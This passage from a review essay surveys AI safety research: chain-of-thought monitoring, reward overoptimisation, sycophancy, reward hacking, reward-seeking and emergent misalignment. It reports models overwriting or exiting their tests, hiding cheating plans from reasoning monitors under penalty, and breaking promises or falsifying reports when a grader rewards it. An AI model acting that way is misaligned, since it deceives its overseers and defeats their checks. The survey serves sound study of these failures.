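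A model may have to write down its reasoning when a task is hard enough. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, in which information moves only from earlier layers to later ones as the network processes each token. To feed a result from a late layer back into an early one, the model has to write a token and then read it. A long chain of steps, each depending on the last, must therefore pass through the text at some point.

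Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this argument has gaps. The model could use words in ways that people can't decode, or write down only the innocent part of its reasoning. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. On easier tasks a model may still think in writing out of habit, but a monitor that relies on this habit can't provide strong evidence of safety.

The training method that makes reasoning informative could also make it unreadable. Rewards for correct answers do not encourage a model to keep reasoning in clear English, and earlier experiments found that models could drift away from it. Developers might also train the reasoning to be shorter or less offensive. Even a reward model that scores only the final answer can affect the reasoning, because many of the same weights produce both. Recipes that end with a reward-model stage, as R1's did, therefore put at least indirect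 pressure on the reasoning. A new architecture could remove the text altogether by letting models reason in internal numbers.

Korbak and colleagues turn these threats into research questions:

- How should researchers measure monitorability, and how much of it is enough to rely on?
- Which kinds of training pressure reduce it, and by how much?
- Can a model hide its reasoning on purpose if it knows that someone is watching?
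- Which architectures make reasoning harder to follow?
- Would monitors work better if they could reason at length or question the model?

Korbak and colleagues also ask developers to publish monitorability results and consider them when training and releasing models. A developer might return to an earlier version of a model if the newer version's reasoning was harder to read. But they don't think readable reasoning should always be protected, since process supervision might make models safer even if it made their reasoning less revealing. They also don't go as far as recommending that companies show users the reasoning, because complaints from users could push a company to train the model to produce reasoning that looks harmless.

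Other researchers quickly took up the agenda. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), published that October, provides a prompt that any capable language model can use to grade reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer). *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), published the same month, lists what developers would have to show before relying on monitors in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. One requirement is evidence about which dangerous tasks a model can do without written reasoning.

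Once it had a theory and a measuring tool that needed few resources, chain-of-thought monitoring began to look like one of Fujimura's standardised packages. The names on the founding paper probably helped too, because junior researchers could infer from them what many likely employers cared about. But the paper also describes in detail how a change of training method could end the agenda, which is unusual for a popular one.

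### What conference counts show

Silva and Oduro provide the most detailed count of what safety researchers publish. They had a language model use titles and abstracts to classify 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025.

The mix of topics changed as well. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, fell from 55.9% of safety papers to 32.5%. Agent foundations, which is theoretical work on how highly capable agents would reason and pursue goals, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Multiplying these shares by the yearly totals gives a different impression:

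| Topic | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and monitoring | 19 papers | 417 papers | 22-fold |
| Red-teaming, robustness, alignment training, safeguards and evaluations | about 6 | about 770 | about 130-fold |
| Agent foundations | 6 | 8 | 1.3-fold |
| Everything else | about 3 | about 90 | about 30-fold |
| All safety papers | 34 | 1,282 | 38-fold |

The number of agent foundations papers stayed nearly flat while other topics grew. Silva and Oduro count 37 over the six years. Of these, 23 appeared from 2021 to 2024, just under six a year. The conferences almost tripled in size, so the topic's share of all accepted papers fell by about half, from 0.09% to 0.04%. Very few of the people who entered safety research through these conferences chose agent foundations.

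The 2020 percentages are also shaky because each paper accounted for three percentage points that year. Silva and Oduro mark shares based on fewer than 50 papers as unstable.

These figures can't show that a training method caused the change, because Silva and Oduro didn't record which method each paper used. But the number of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, after ChatGPT appeared but before R1, which suggests that the spread of chatbots mattered more than any switch between algorithms.

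The definition of safety also affects the result. Silva and Oduro based their categories on research agendas published in 2025 and left out most work on the reliability of narrower systems. They classed as safety only 27% of the 1,882 papers that an earlier study had given that label. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) used a broader definition in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of 383 papers published up to November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and many others covered adversarial attacks or the safe control of reinforcement learning agents. Under a definition like that, the field would have looked much larger in 2020, and its growth since then less dramatic. Silva and Oduro are mainly concerned that none of the 2,182 safety papers in their six-year sample names Black communities in its abstract.

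Both studies miss much safety research. Silva and Oduro exclude workshops, preprints and company reports, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that they left out online forums such as LessWrong, where much of the field's discussion takes place. These gaps especially affect agent foundations, whose researchers often publish on forums. One of its main centres, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also kept its research private by default for a time. Newer agendas rarely appear in the conference data either. Silva and Oduro count only 18 papers on monitoring and two on AI control in six years.

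Two other counts show how common preference training became, though neither separates RLHF from DPO. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, grouped more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences by topic and found that preference alignment had passed 200 papers a year by 2025. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) reports that "general alignment", a category that includes RLHF, DPO and reward modelling, made up 82.9% of alignment publications by 2025. The rest covered subjects such as conflicting values and models that ask for clarification.

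The 82.9% figure is probably too high as a measure of what researchers worked on. It comes from keyword searches, and the search for general alignment used very common terms such as "instruction tuning", which many papers mention in passing. The other searches used rarer phrases such as "negotiable alignment", and a researcher could easily work on conflicting values without using any of those phrases.

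### Did RLHF displace its own goal?

Several of the people who developed RLHF for language models meant it as a first step towards scalable oversight. Around 2018, Paul Christiano was working on iterated amplification, in which a person uses copies of an AI system to help judge harder and harder tasks. Geoffrey Irving proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both methods require a model that can learn from expensive human judgements, and RLHF provides a way to train one.

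Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, argues that RLHF, the first step, replaced the goal. Ngo says that the engineering soon lost its connection to the theory, and that the papers leading up to InstructGPT differ little from what someone trying only to build more capable AI would have written. Ngo writes of the step after RLHF, "To a first approximation, this next thing never came." Anthropic instead handed more of the supervision to AI systems, beginning with Constitutional AI. Meanwhile, RLHF helped produce ChatGPT, which brought billions of dollars into AI development.

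Christiano answered much of this question in 2023. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on costly human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in the problems that would follow. Building a simple version showed that it could work and let researchers test their predictions. Christiano had planned a first amplification prototype with language models for the end of 2018, but the schedule was about two and a half times too optimistic. He left OpenAI in early 2021 to return to theory.

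Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, argues in the comments on Ngo's post that researchers needed RLHF as a baseline. If they had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have known whether the debating helped or whether the model had just learned from the human labels. This is a good reason for doing the early experiments, but a much weaker one for the years of work spent turning RLHF into a product.

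The two sides also disagree about how much RLHF sped up AI. Christiano wrote that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good example dialogues, and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. Ngo replied that labellers preferred a small InstructGPT model to one more than 100 times its size. He said the larger model had undergone supervised fine-tuning, but OpenAI's headline comparison was with the original GPT-3, which had not. That comparison therefore doesn't show how much RLHF added to fine-tuning on examples.

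Ngo's other example is the early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which gave hostile and erratic answers and, according to Ngo, was not trained with RLHF. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, used the same example against Christiano in the comments on his post, but Habryka relied on another writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Their estimates were closer than their rhetoric suggested. Both estimates cover the whole product, and RLHF accounts for only part of the effect. Christiano put the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models at a few days.

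Christiano also defended faster progress by arguing that it prevents an "overhang", a build-up of unused potential that could later cause a sudden jump in capabilities. Ngo objects that people can use this argument to excuse speeding up almost anything if they assume something else will slow progress later. In the comments on his post, Christiano says the main argument for harm concerns safety-minded researchers' part in training language models, not their work on RLHF.

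The evidence is mixed on whether the next step "never came". Silva and Oduro count 113 conference papers mainly about scalable oversight, about 5% of the safety papers in their count, and Anthropic has a team working on it. Ngo knows of only two attempts at more principled research on the subject at OpenAI, and says neither got far. Neither Ngo nor Christiano counts how many RLHF researchers later moved on to amplification or debate, a count that would test displacement more directly.

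Part of the delay was technical. In the comments on his post, Christiano admits that he expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and that he was off by a factor of about 100 in model size. He considers this the most convincing argument against the value of the early work, because researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and used the time to work on ideas that worked with small models.

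Ngo has also conceded that RLHF may have been "a reasonable bet at the time" that looks bad only in hindsight. He was replying after a commenter pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and a long-standing critic of Christiano's approach, had welcomed an early RLHF paper on summarising text. Yudkowsky had explained that he liked the paper because the researchers expected the reward model to fail under too much optimisation and measured when it did.

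## Do safety findings still hold when the training method changes?

The early RLHF paper that Yudkowsky welcomed measured when a reward model stops being reliable. Researchers have since measured that failure more precisely and documented several others, while the preferred training method has changed twice. Whether a finding still holds after such a change depends on which part of the old method produced it: the source of the reward, the data, the loss function or the use of fresh outputs.

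### Overoptimisation of learned rewards

Measuring overoptimisation requires many expensive human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called this the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of them, and then optimised a language model against one proxy at a time. They used the gold model's scores to check whether the answers were really improving.

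The researchers compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score wins. Best-of-n leaves the model's weights alone, but it still shifts the answers that users see. The size of that shift has a simple formula:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of about 5.9, and picking the best of 60,000 gives about 10. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

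$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants differ between the two methods. In each case, $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ for best-of-n, the gold score is $d - 0.1d^2$, which peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$. It falls to 1.6 at $d = 8$ and is back to its starting value of 0 at $d = 10$, although the proxy score keeps rising.

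Those constants are only for illustration. Reaching a $d$ of 5, which means a KL divergence of 25, would take best-of-n about 200 billion answers to each question. Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000, where $d$ is about 3.2. But they had chosen the formula using data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, so it successfully predicted the results at 60,000.

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse, so KL is a poor scale for comparing methods. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score made the two methods look much more alike. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better results, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A language model five times as large reached its best gold score at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had about the same effect on quality as stopping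 early.

All this suggests that the problem comes mainly from the reward model and its data. Real RLHF may go wrong sooner than it did in these experiments, though. The gold model always gave the same verdict on the same pair, whereas OpenAI's labellers often disagreed with one another. The gold model also had the same architecture as the proxies, so it may have shared some of their mistakes.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) brings the amount of data into the formula. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and performance grew roughly in proportion to

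$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. If we ignore constant factors, 100,000 comparisons support a budget of about 11.5, and doubling that budget takes 10 billion comparisons. This formula gives the best performance that the data allows, so it levels off where Gao's curves turn down. The researchers tested it on best-of-n and on policy tilting, which reweights a model's answers by their reward. Nobody should assume that it also fits GRPO.

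A partial remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. If three models score an answer 2.0, 1.8 and −0.5, the average is still 1.1, but a cautious developer can use the lowest score instead. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach in a set-up modelled on Gao's. The approach nearly eliminated overoptimisation with best-of-n and reduced it with PPO. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) was less encouraging. It found that members of an ensemble often make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement proves little. Ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but models could still exploit both kinds.

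### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimisation still occurs with DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model from which to build an ensemble. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method that stops pushing two answers apart once the gap between them is wide enough. They tried seven strengths of the KL constraint and had GPT-4 compare the results with summaries written by people.

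Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference model. With a loose constraint, models often did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. They had not yet seen any example twice, so memorisation of repeated examples is unlikely to explain the decline.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$, the form of Gao's law for best-of-n, did about as well. The pattern of win rates rising and then falling carried over to DPO more clearly than any exact equation did.

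The cause is probably different in DPO than in RLHF. In RLHF, the model keeps writing new answers, and the reward model may badly overrate the unfamiliar ones. DPO never scores new answers, and Rafailov and colleagues point instead to its under-constrained loss, which compares the probabilities of the two answers in each pair but hardly restricts any other answers. The model can therefore fit the pairs while shifting probability to text that nobody has judged.

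Overoptimisation can occur even when no fresh outputs are sampled during training. The loss affects how severe it is. IPO held up better than DPO or SLiC, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. Larger models also held up better. Under DPO the language model is also the reward model, so this fits Gao's finding that larger reward models were better, though it may look inconsistent with Gao's result on language model size.

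Developers also can't rely on DPO's own training statistics to decide when to stop training. Neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly was closely related to the quality of its summaries. Correcting for DPO's tendency to produce longer answers didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

### When a program gives the reward

A checking program may have gaps, even though it has no learned preferences to exploit. Tests for code cover only some inputs, and a model may tamper with the tests. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 study by OpenAI, describes a training run in which a frontier reasoning model often wrote out plans for subverting its coding tasks. One trick was to make the program exit before the tests could fail.

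Smaller models can learn such tricks too. In an environment where it could overwrite the function that tested its code, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to do so within about 100 training steps in every run. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, by contrast, models learned to cheat very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. This held when EleutherAI varied the mix of exploits, the settings and the number of attempts. The study compared the rewards from an insecure checker with those from a secure one, much as Gao compared a proxy with a gold model.

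Both results make sense if reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already tries. Suppose GRPO draws a group of 16 answers to each problem. If one answer in 1,000 contains an exploit, only 1.6% of groups will include one, compared with 56% if the rate is one in 20. A model that rarely tries to cheat may therefore finish training before cheating has been rewarded often enough to take hold, but a prompt that suggests cheating removes this protection by making exploits more common from the start.

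Learning to exploit a checker depends on outputs generated during training, since the model has to produce the exploit itself. Overoptimisation in DPO doesn't depend on fresh outputs in this way. Collecting more comparisons improves a reward model, but training on more problems with the same loophole only gives a model more practice at using it, so the developer has to repair the checker.

Gao's curves also probably don't describe this kind of failure. They show proxy reward and true quality diverging gradually, whereas a model that learns to overwrite its tests can go from attempting the task to earning full reward for worthless code within a few updates. No one seems to have published an equivalent of Gao's laws for checking programs, even though these programs now supply much of the reward in open recipes.

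### Sycophancy and the withdrawn ChatGPT update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Perez, Ringer and colleagues measured it in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) by giving models questions from users who had described themselves and their views. Larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion, and RLHF didn't eliminate this tendency.

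In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for a cause of sycophancy. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), they found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and then examined existing human preference data. People were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, so training a model on their choices would slightly reward it for agreeing.

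In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to *Reinforcement Learning 101*, the updated model validated wrong answers, copied the user's position and opened its replies with flattery. OpenAI explained that May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

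The main results had been public for at least 18 months by then. Researchers had also proposed remedies, including synthetic training data and targeted fine-tuning. OpenAI had people working on sycophancy, but it didn't test for it when deciding whether a model was ready for release. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its standard evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it.

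A trial of that kind can't catch sycophancy, because it measures whether users like the answers, and a sycophantic model is good at giving answers users like. The research had identified the danger correctly, but the company failed to test for it before release. A new source of reward caused the trouble, so someone who thought of sycophancy as a fault of PPO would have missed the cause.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira et al., 2026) explains mathematically how a small bias in the labels becomes a large one in the model. For example, a reference model might agree with the user in 30% of its answers, and labellers might pick an agreeing answer over an equally good disagreeing one 62% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model learns to give agreement about half a point extra. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective then multiplies the odds of agreement by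 $e^{0.5/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. Agreement rises from 30% to 54% if $\beta$ is 0.5, and to 98% if $\beta$ is 0.1.

That example assumes that agreement is the only thing affecting the reward. More generally, let $s(x,y)$ measure how far an answer endorses the user's view. When the optimisation is weak,

$$\text{change in average } s \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(s(x,y),\, r(x,y)\big).$$

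Shapira and colleagues show that the sign of the covariance between endorsing the user and the reward model's score determines whether training makes the model more or less sycophantic. The covariance is positive if answers that endorse the user tend to score higher. A developer could in principle estimate the covariance before training, from a sample of the starting model's answers and the reward model's scores for them.

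The calculation uses the solution that PPO and DPO both aim for, so switching from one to the other shouldn't remove the bias. Switching to a checking program might remove it, because a program that compares an answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem gives no extra reward for flattery and penalises a model that accepts a user's mistaken sum. But R1 and *Rufus-Air* both used learned reward models in their last stage, so a bias towards agreement could return there. The size of this effect in recipes like these is still an open question, and it matters to anyone who assumes that RLVR has made the older sycophancy research obsolete.

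### Penalties on written reasoning

In OpenAI's 2025 study, a monitor that read the reasoning model's chain of thought caught far more reward hacking than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs. The monitor was just GPT-4o with a prompt. An obvious next step would be to penalise the model whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat.

*CoT Monitoring* tested a penalty for reasoning that revealed plans to cheat. Those plans largely disappeared from the model's reasoning, but under heavy training the cheating continued. The model had learned to stop writing about its cheating, which made monitoring its reasoning much less useful.

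Google has since seen the same thing happen by accident. Its safety report for the Gemini 4 Argon model (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also reached the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. During training, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of cases in which the model said nothing about the hack rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

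The 61% figure can mislead because it is based on word counts, not hack counts. Suppose the suspicious features rise in proportion to the number of hacks. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the fall in vocabulary would then come from the model writing less about each hack.

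In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the reward, the amount of hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though the two runs were small and may have differed in other ways. The accident also shows that a developer has to check which parts of a model's output can affect the reward.

The source of the reward matters in both cases, particularly whether the reward depends on the model's reasoning. The same should happen with DPO if labellers reject answers whose reasoning mentions cheating, although a fixed set of pairs gives the model fewer chances to learn which wording avoids the penalty. This comparison would be cheap to run on an open model.

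Results from one company's models may also not apply to another's. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on CoTControl, a benchmark for how well models can control their chain of thought. Google released the model before the benchmark existed, so this wasn't known at the time. A model with more control over its reasoning might start leaving things out of it under less pressure.

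### Measuring sensitivity to the grader

The findings so far concern particular failures. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general disposition that might lie behind some of them. They call a model reward-seeking if it forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour to match. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should please the grader and answers 4.

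Reward hacking is different from reward-seeking. A model can learn to skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it predicts that good behaviour will score highly.

Prompts like the one about odd numbers are an unreliable test, since a model may suspect that the information is a trap. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed by training it on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and academic papers. They made two copies of the same model. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python) and a developer that prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use comprehensions:

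$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader likes them, developer doesn't}) - \text{rate}(\text{developer likes them, grader doesn't}).$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The test cleverly sets the grader against another authority. With the grader's preference alone, a model might use comprehensions because it treated them as the user's preference too, or because the text it had just processed mentioned them often.

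Højmark and colleagues applied the test at several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as the user and the developer, the gap stayed small throughout.

The effect wasn't limited to coding style. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. Whether the late version of the model kept its promise depended heavily on whether its documents described a grader that rewards honesty or one that rewards finishing the task by any means. The early version's behaviour depended on this much less. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.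 This is a problem for safety testing because a model that is honest only when it expects honesty to score well can pass an honesty test.

Højmark and colleagues also checked the measurement on models whose dispositions they already knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards, and its grader gap was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5. Højmark's team also trained three models to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and the test correctly identified each model's target on short programming tasks.

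This test remains useful when training methods change because it needs only a model that researchers can fine-tune. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, suggests using the same procedure for other dispositions that are hard to test with prompts. The finding about o3 applies less widely than the test, because it comes from one run at one company, and comparing early with late stages can't separate the effect of checkable rewards from that of the training tasks or the amount of training. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find the effect in Olmo 3, so RLVR alone may not be enough to produce it.

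### How traits spread during reinforcement learning

Several groups have used mathematics from evolutionary biology to explain why such traits spread. A model's answers vary, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Any trait that tends to come with a high score therefore becomes more common, whether or not the designers wanted it.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which divides the change in a population's average trait $\bar z$ into two terms:

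$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z].$$

Here $w$ is relative fitness, scaled to average 1. The first term is selection, in which answers with the trait become more or less common. The second is transmission, the change in the trait itself from one generation to the next. The researchers trained a model on GSM8K with GRPO and followed three features of its internal activity. In one test they trained for 20 steps with the trait scores held fixed, which leaves only selection. A feature's initial correlation with reward was a guide to whether it would rise or fall, but not to how far or how fast.

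The first term is closely related to Shapira's covariance, although one group studied human preferences and the other studied arithmetic problems with known answers. This is probably the best candidate so far for knowledge that doesn't depend on the training method. To predict where training will push a trait, researchers can start by measuring how the trait covaries with reward in the model's current answers.

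The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses a similar idea to predict the results of GRPO from the model after supervised fine-tuning. If a behaviour appears in a fraction $\pi$ of the answers and has an average advantage of $\bar A$, each batch increases its weight by an amount proportional to $\pi \bar A$. If the behaviour scores $g$ standard deviations above the alternatives, then $\bar A = (1-\pi)g$, because advantages average zero within a group. The increase is therefore proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)g$, so a behaviour that appears in 10% of answers gets about nine times the increase of one with the same $g$ that appears in 1%. This fits EleutherAI's trouble in getting models to cheat without a hint.

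Beam tested its predictions against 318 post-training runs. It found that a behaviour's frequency after fine-tuning is informative, but that reinforcement learning can change it dramatically, so a safety test after fine-tuning can't replace one at the end of training. Predictions improved when they combined the frequency after fine-tuning with the behaviour's advantage under the reward.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research propose a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It expresses the training pressures on a trait as measurable quantities, and the team checked it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. They aim to identify which pressure makes a misaligned trait more common, so that developers can remove the cause and not just penalise the symptom.

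One of the framework's predictions is that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training should favour strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. If 10,000 updates are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets about 100 chances to be useful, while attention to the grader could help in all 10,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start. If this is right, the risk depends on the range of training tasks as well as on the algorithm, and leading laboratories train on a very wide range. Højmark's o3 run is compatible with the prediction but doesn't test it, because nobody varied the range of tasks while keeping everything else the same.

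These results don't make the choice of method irrelevant. DPO learns from fixed preference pairs, so the association that matters should be the one in the dataset, which can't change as the model changes. Multi-teacher distillation replaces reward with a teacher's signal, so a trait might pass to the student because the teacher has it, even if the trait was never rewarded.

| Finding | Methods tested | What carried over | What is untested |
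|---|---|---|---|
| Too much optimisation lowers quality | Best-of-n, PPO, DPO, IPO, SLiC | The rise and fall in quality, with or without a separate reward model | Whether similar laws hold for GRPO and checking programs |
| Ensembles of reward models reduce the damage | Best-of-n, PPO | Partial protection under both | Recipes that end with GRPO and a reward model |
| Models exploit faulty checking programs | Reinforcement learning on code | Cheating in some set-ups, but hardly any in EleutherAI's unless prompted | How the risk grows with longer training |
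| Biased preferences make models sycophantic | RLHF and commercial assistants | The bias in theory extends to DPO, which has the same optimum | The size of the effect after long training with checkable rewards |
| Penalising reasoning hides cheating | Reinforcement learning at OpenAI and Google | Less open discussion of cheating while cheating continued | DPO on pairs that include reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking | One o3 run, Olmo 3 | The increase did not appear in Olmo 3 | Which part of the training causes it |
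| A trait's link with reward predicts its spread | GRPO and other reinforcement learning pipelines | The direction of change | DPO and multi-teacher distillation |

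## Are safety results replicated before attention moves on?

A popular safety finding usually attracts follow-up studies within a few months, but a careful replication can take more than a year, and some influential results have never had one.

The easiest way to check a result is to rerun the original code on the original data. Writing new code from the paper's description and running the study again takes more work, and testing the underlying claim with other models, training methods or measurements takes more still. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, similarly distinguish reproducibility, replicability and conceptual replicability, and regard conceptually replicable results as the most robust. Rerunning code is the weakest check because it repeats the original's mistakes. Anyone who had rerun Li's code before Li fixed the seed bug would have got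 the same misleading results.

Independent replications often fail for lack of detail. *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of AI agents, cites an effort to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without the authors' code, which succeeded for 162 of them (64%).

### What biology shows about popular topics

Biologists can check thousands of published claims at once, because automated experiments test huge numbers of combinations whether or not anyone finds them interesting. *Large-Scale Assessment of the Effect of Popularity on the Reliability of Research* (Pfeiffer and Hoffmann, 2009) used such data to check claims about which yeast proteins interact. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann collected more than 60,000 statements about 30,000 interactions from titles and abstracts, and measured a protein's popularity by how often it appeared in the literature.

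Competition in a popular research area might tempt researchers to adjust their data or tests until a result looks significant, which would make individual claims less reliable. And if many teams test the same false idea, one of them will eventually get a positive result by luck.

To separate these effects, Pfeiffer and Hoffmann fitted the formula

$$\ln\frac{w}{1-w} = a + b\,\ln(P_i P_j),$$

where $w$ is the probability that the automated experiments confirm a claim, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the popularity of the two proteins. When they counted every statement separately, $b$ was −0.02, so a tenfold rise in $P_iP_j$ lowers the odds of confirmation by about 5%. When they counted each interaction once, however many papers reported it, $b$ was −0.20, and the same rise lowers the odds by 37%. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the number of attempts, not from worse individual studies.

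The automated experiments confirmed only 17% of the statements, partly because they can't detect some kinds of interaction. They may also miss real interactions that occur only under special conditions, and papers on popular proteins may report more of those. Interactions that appeared more often in the literature were still more likely to be confirmed. The rate was 8% for those that appeared fewer than three times and up to 40% for those that appeared more than 50 times.

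Replications are weaker evidence when the same people do them. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, used a large automated experiment to check 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a human gene. The direction matched for 55.6% of the claims, compared with 50.3% expected by chance. Among effects that the experiment found consistently across conditions, claims from a single paper matched 19% more often than chance, and the best-supported claims, with about seven papers each, matched 45.5% more often than chance (95% confidence interval 21.8% to 74.2%).

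Danchev and colleagues took 2,493 claims, each supported by several papers, and measured how much those papers had in common. The odds of a match were 6.3 times as high (4.1 to 9.8) for claims whose papers were the most socially independent as for claims whose papers were the least. Independence of methods made about the same difference. In the most centralised communities, where a few people write most of the papers, the odds were 64% lower than in the least centralised. A claim supported by many papers from a centralised community was about as likely to match as a claim supported by one paper.

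The study can't prove that independence made claims more reliable, since independent teams may prefer to follow up more robust claims. Matching the direction of an effect is also a lenient test. But the pattern fits Kang and colleagues' finding that socially closed subfields collapse more often, and it is a reason to ask how independent the replications are in safety research.

### Emergent misalignment

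Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave broadly. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in February 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. A copy trained on secure code did not give such answers.

The size of the effect was uncertain from the start. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original team had picked its eight main questions because they produced interesting behaviour. The model gave misaligned answers to those questions 20% of the time, but only 6% of the time to 48 questions the team had preregistered.

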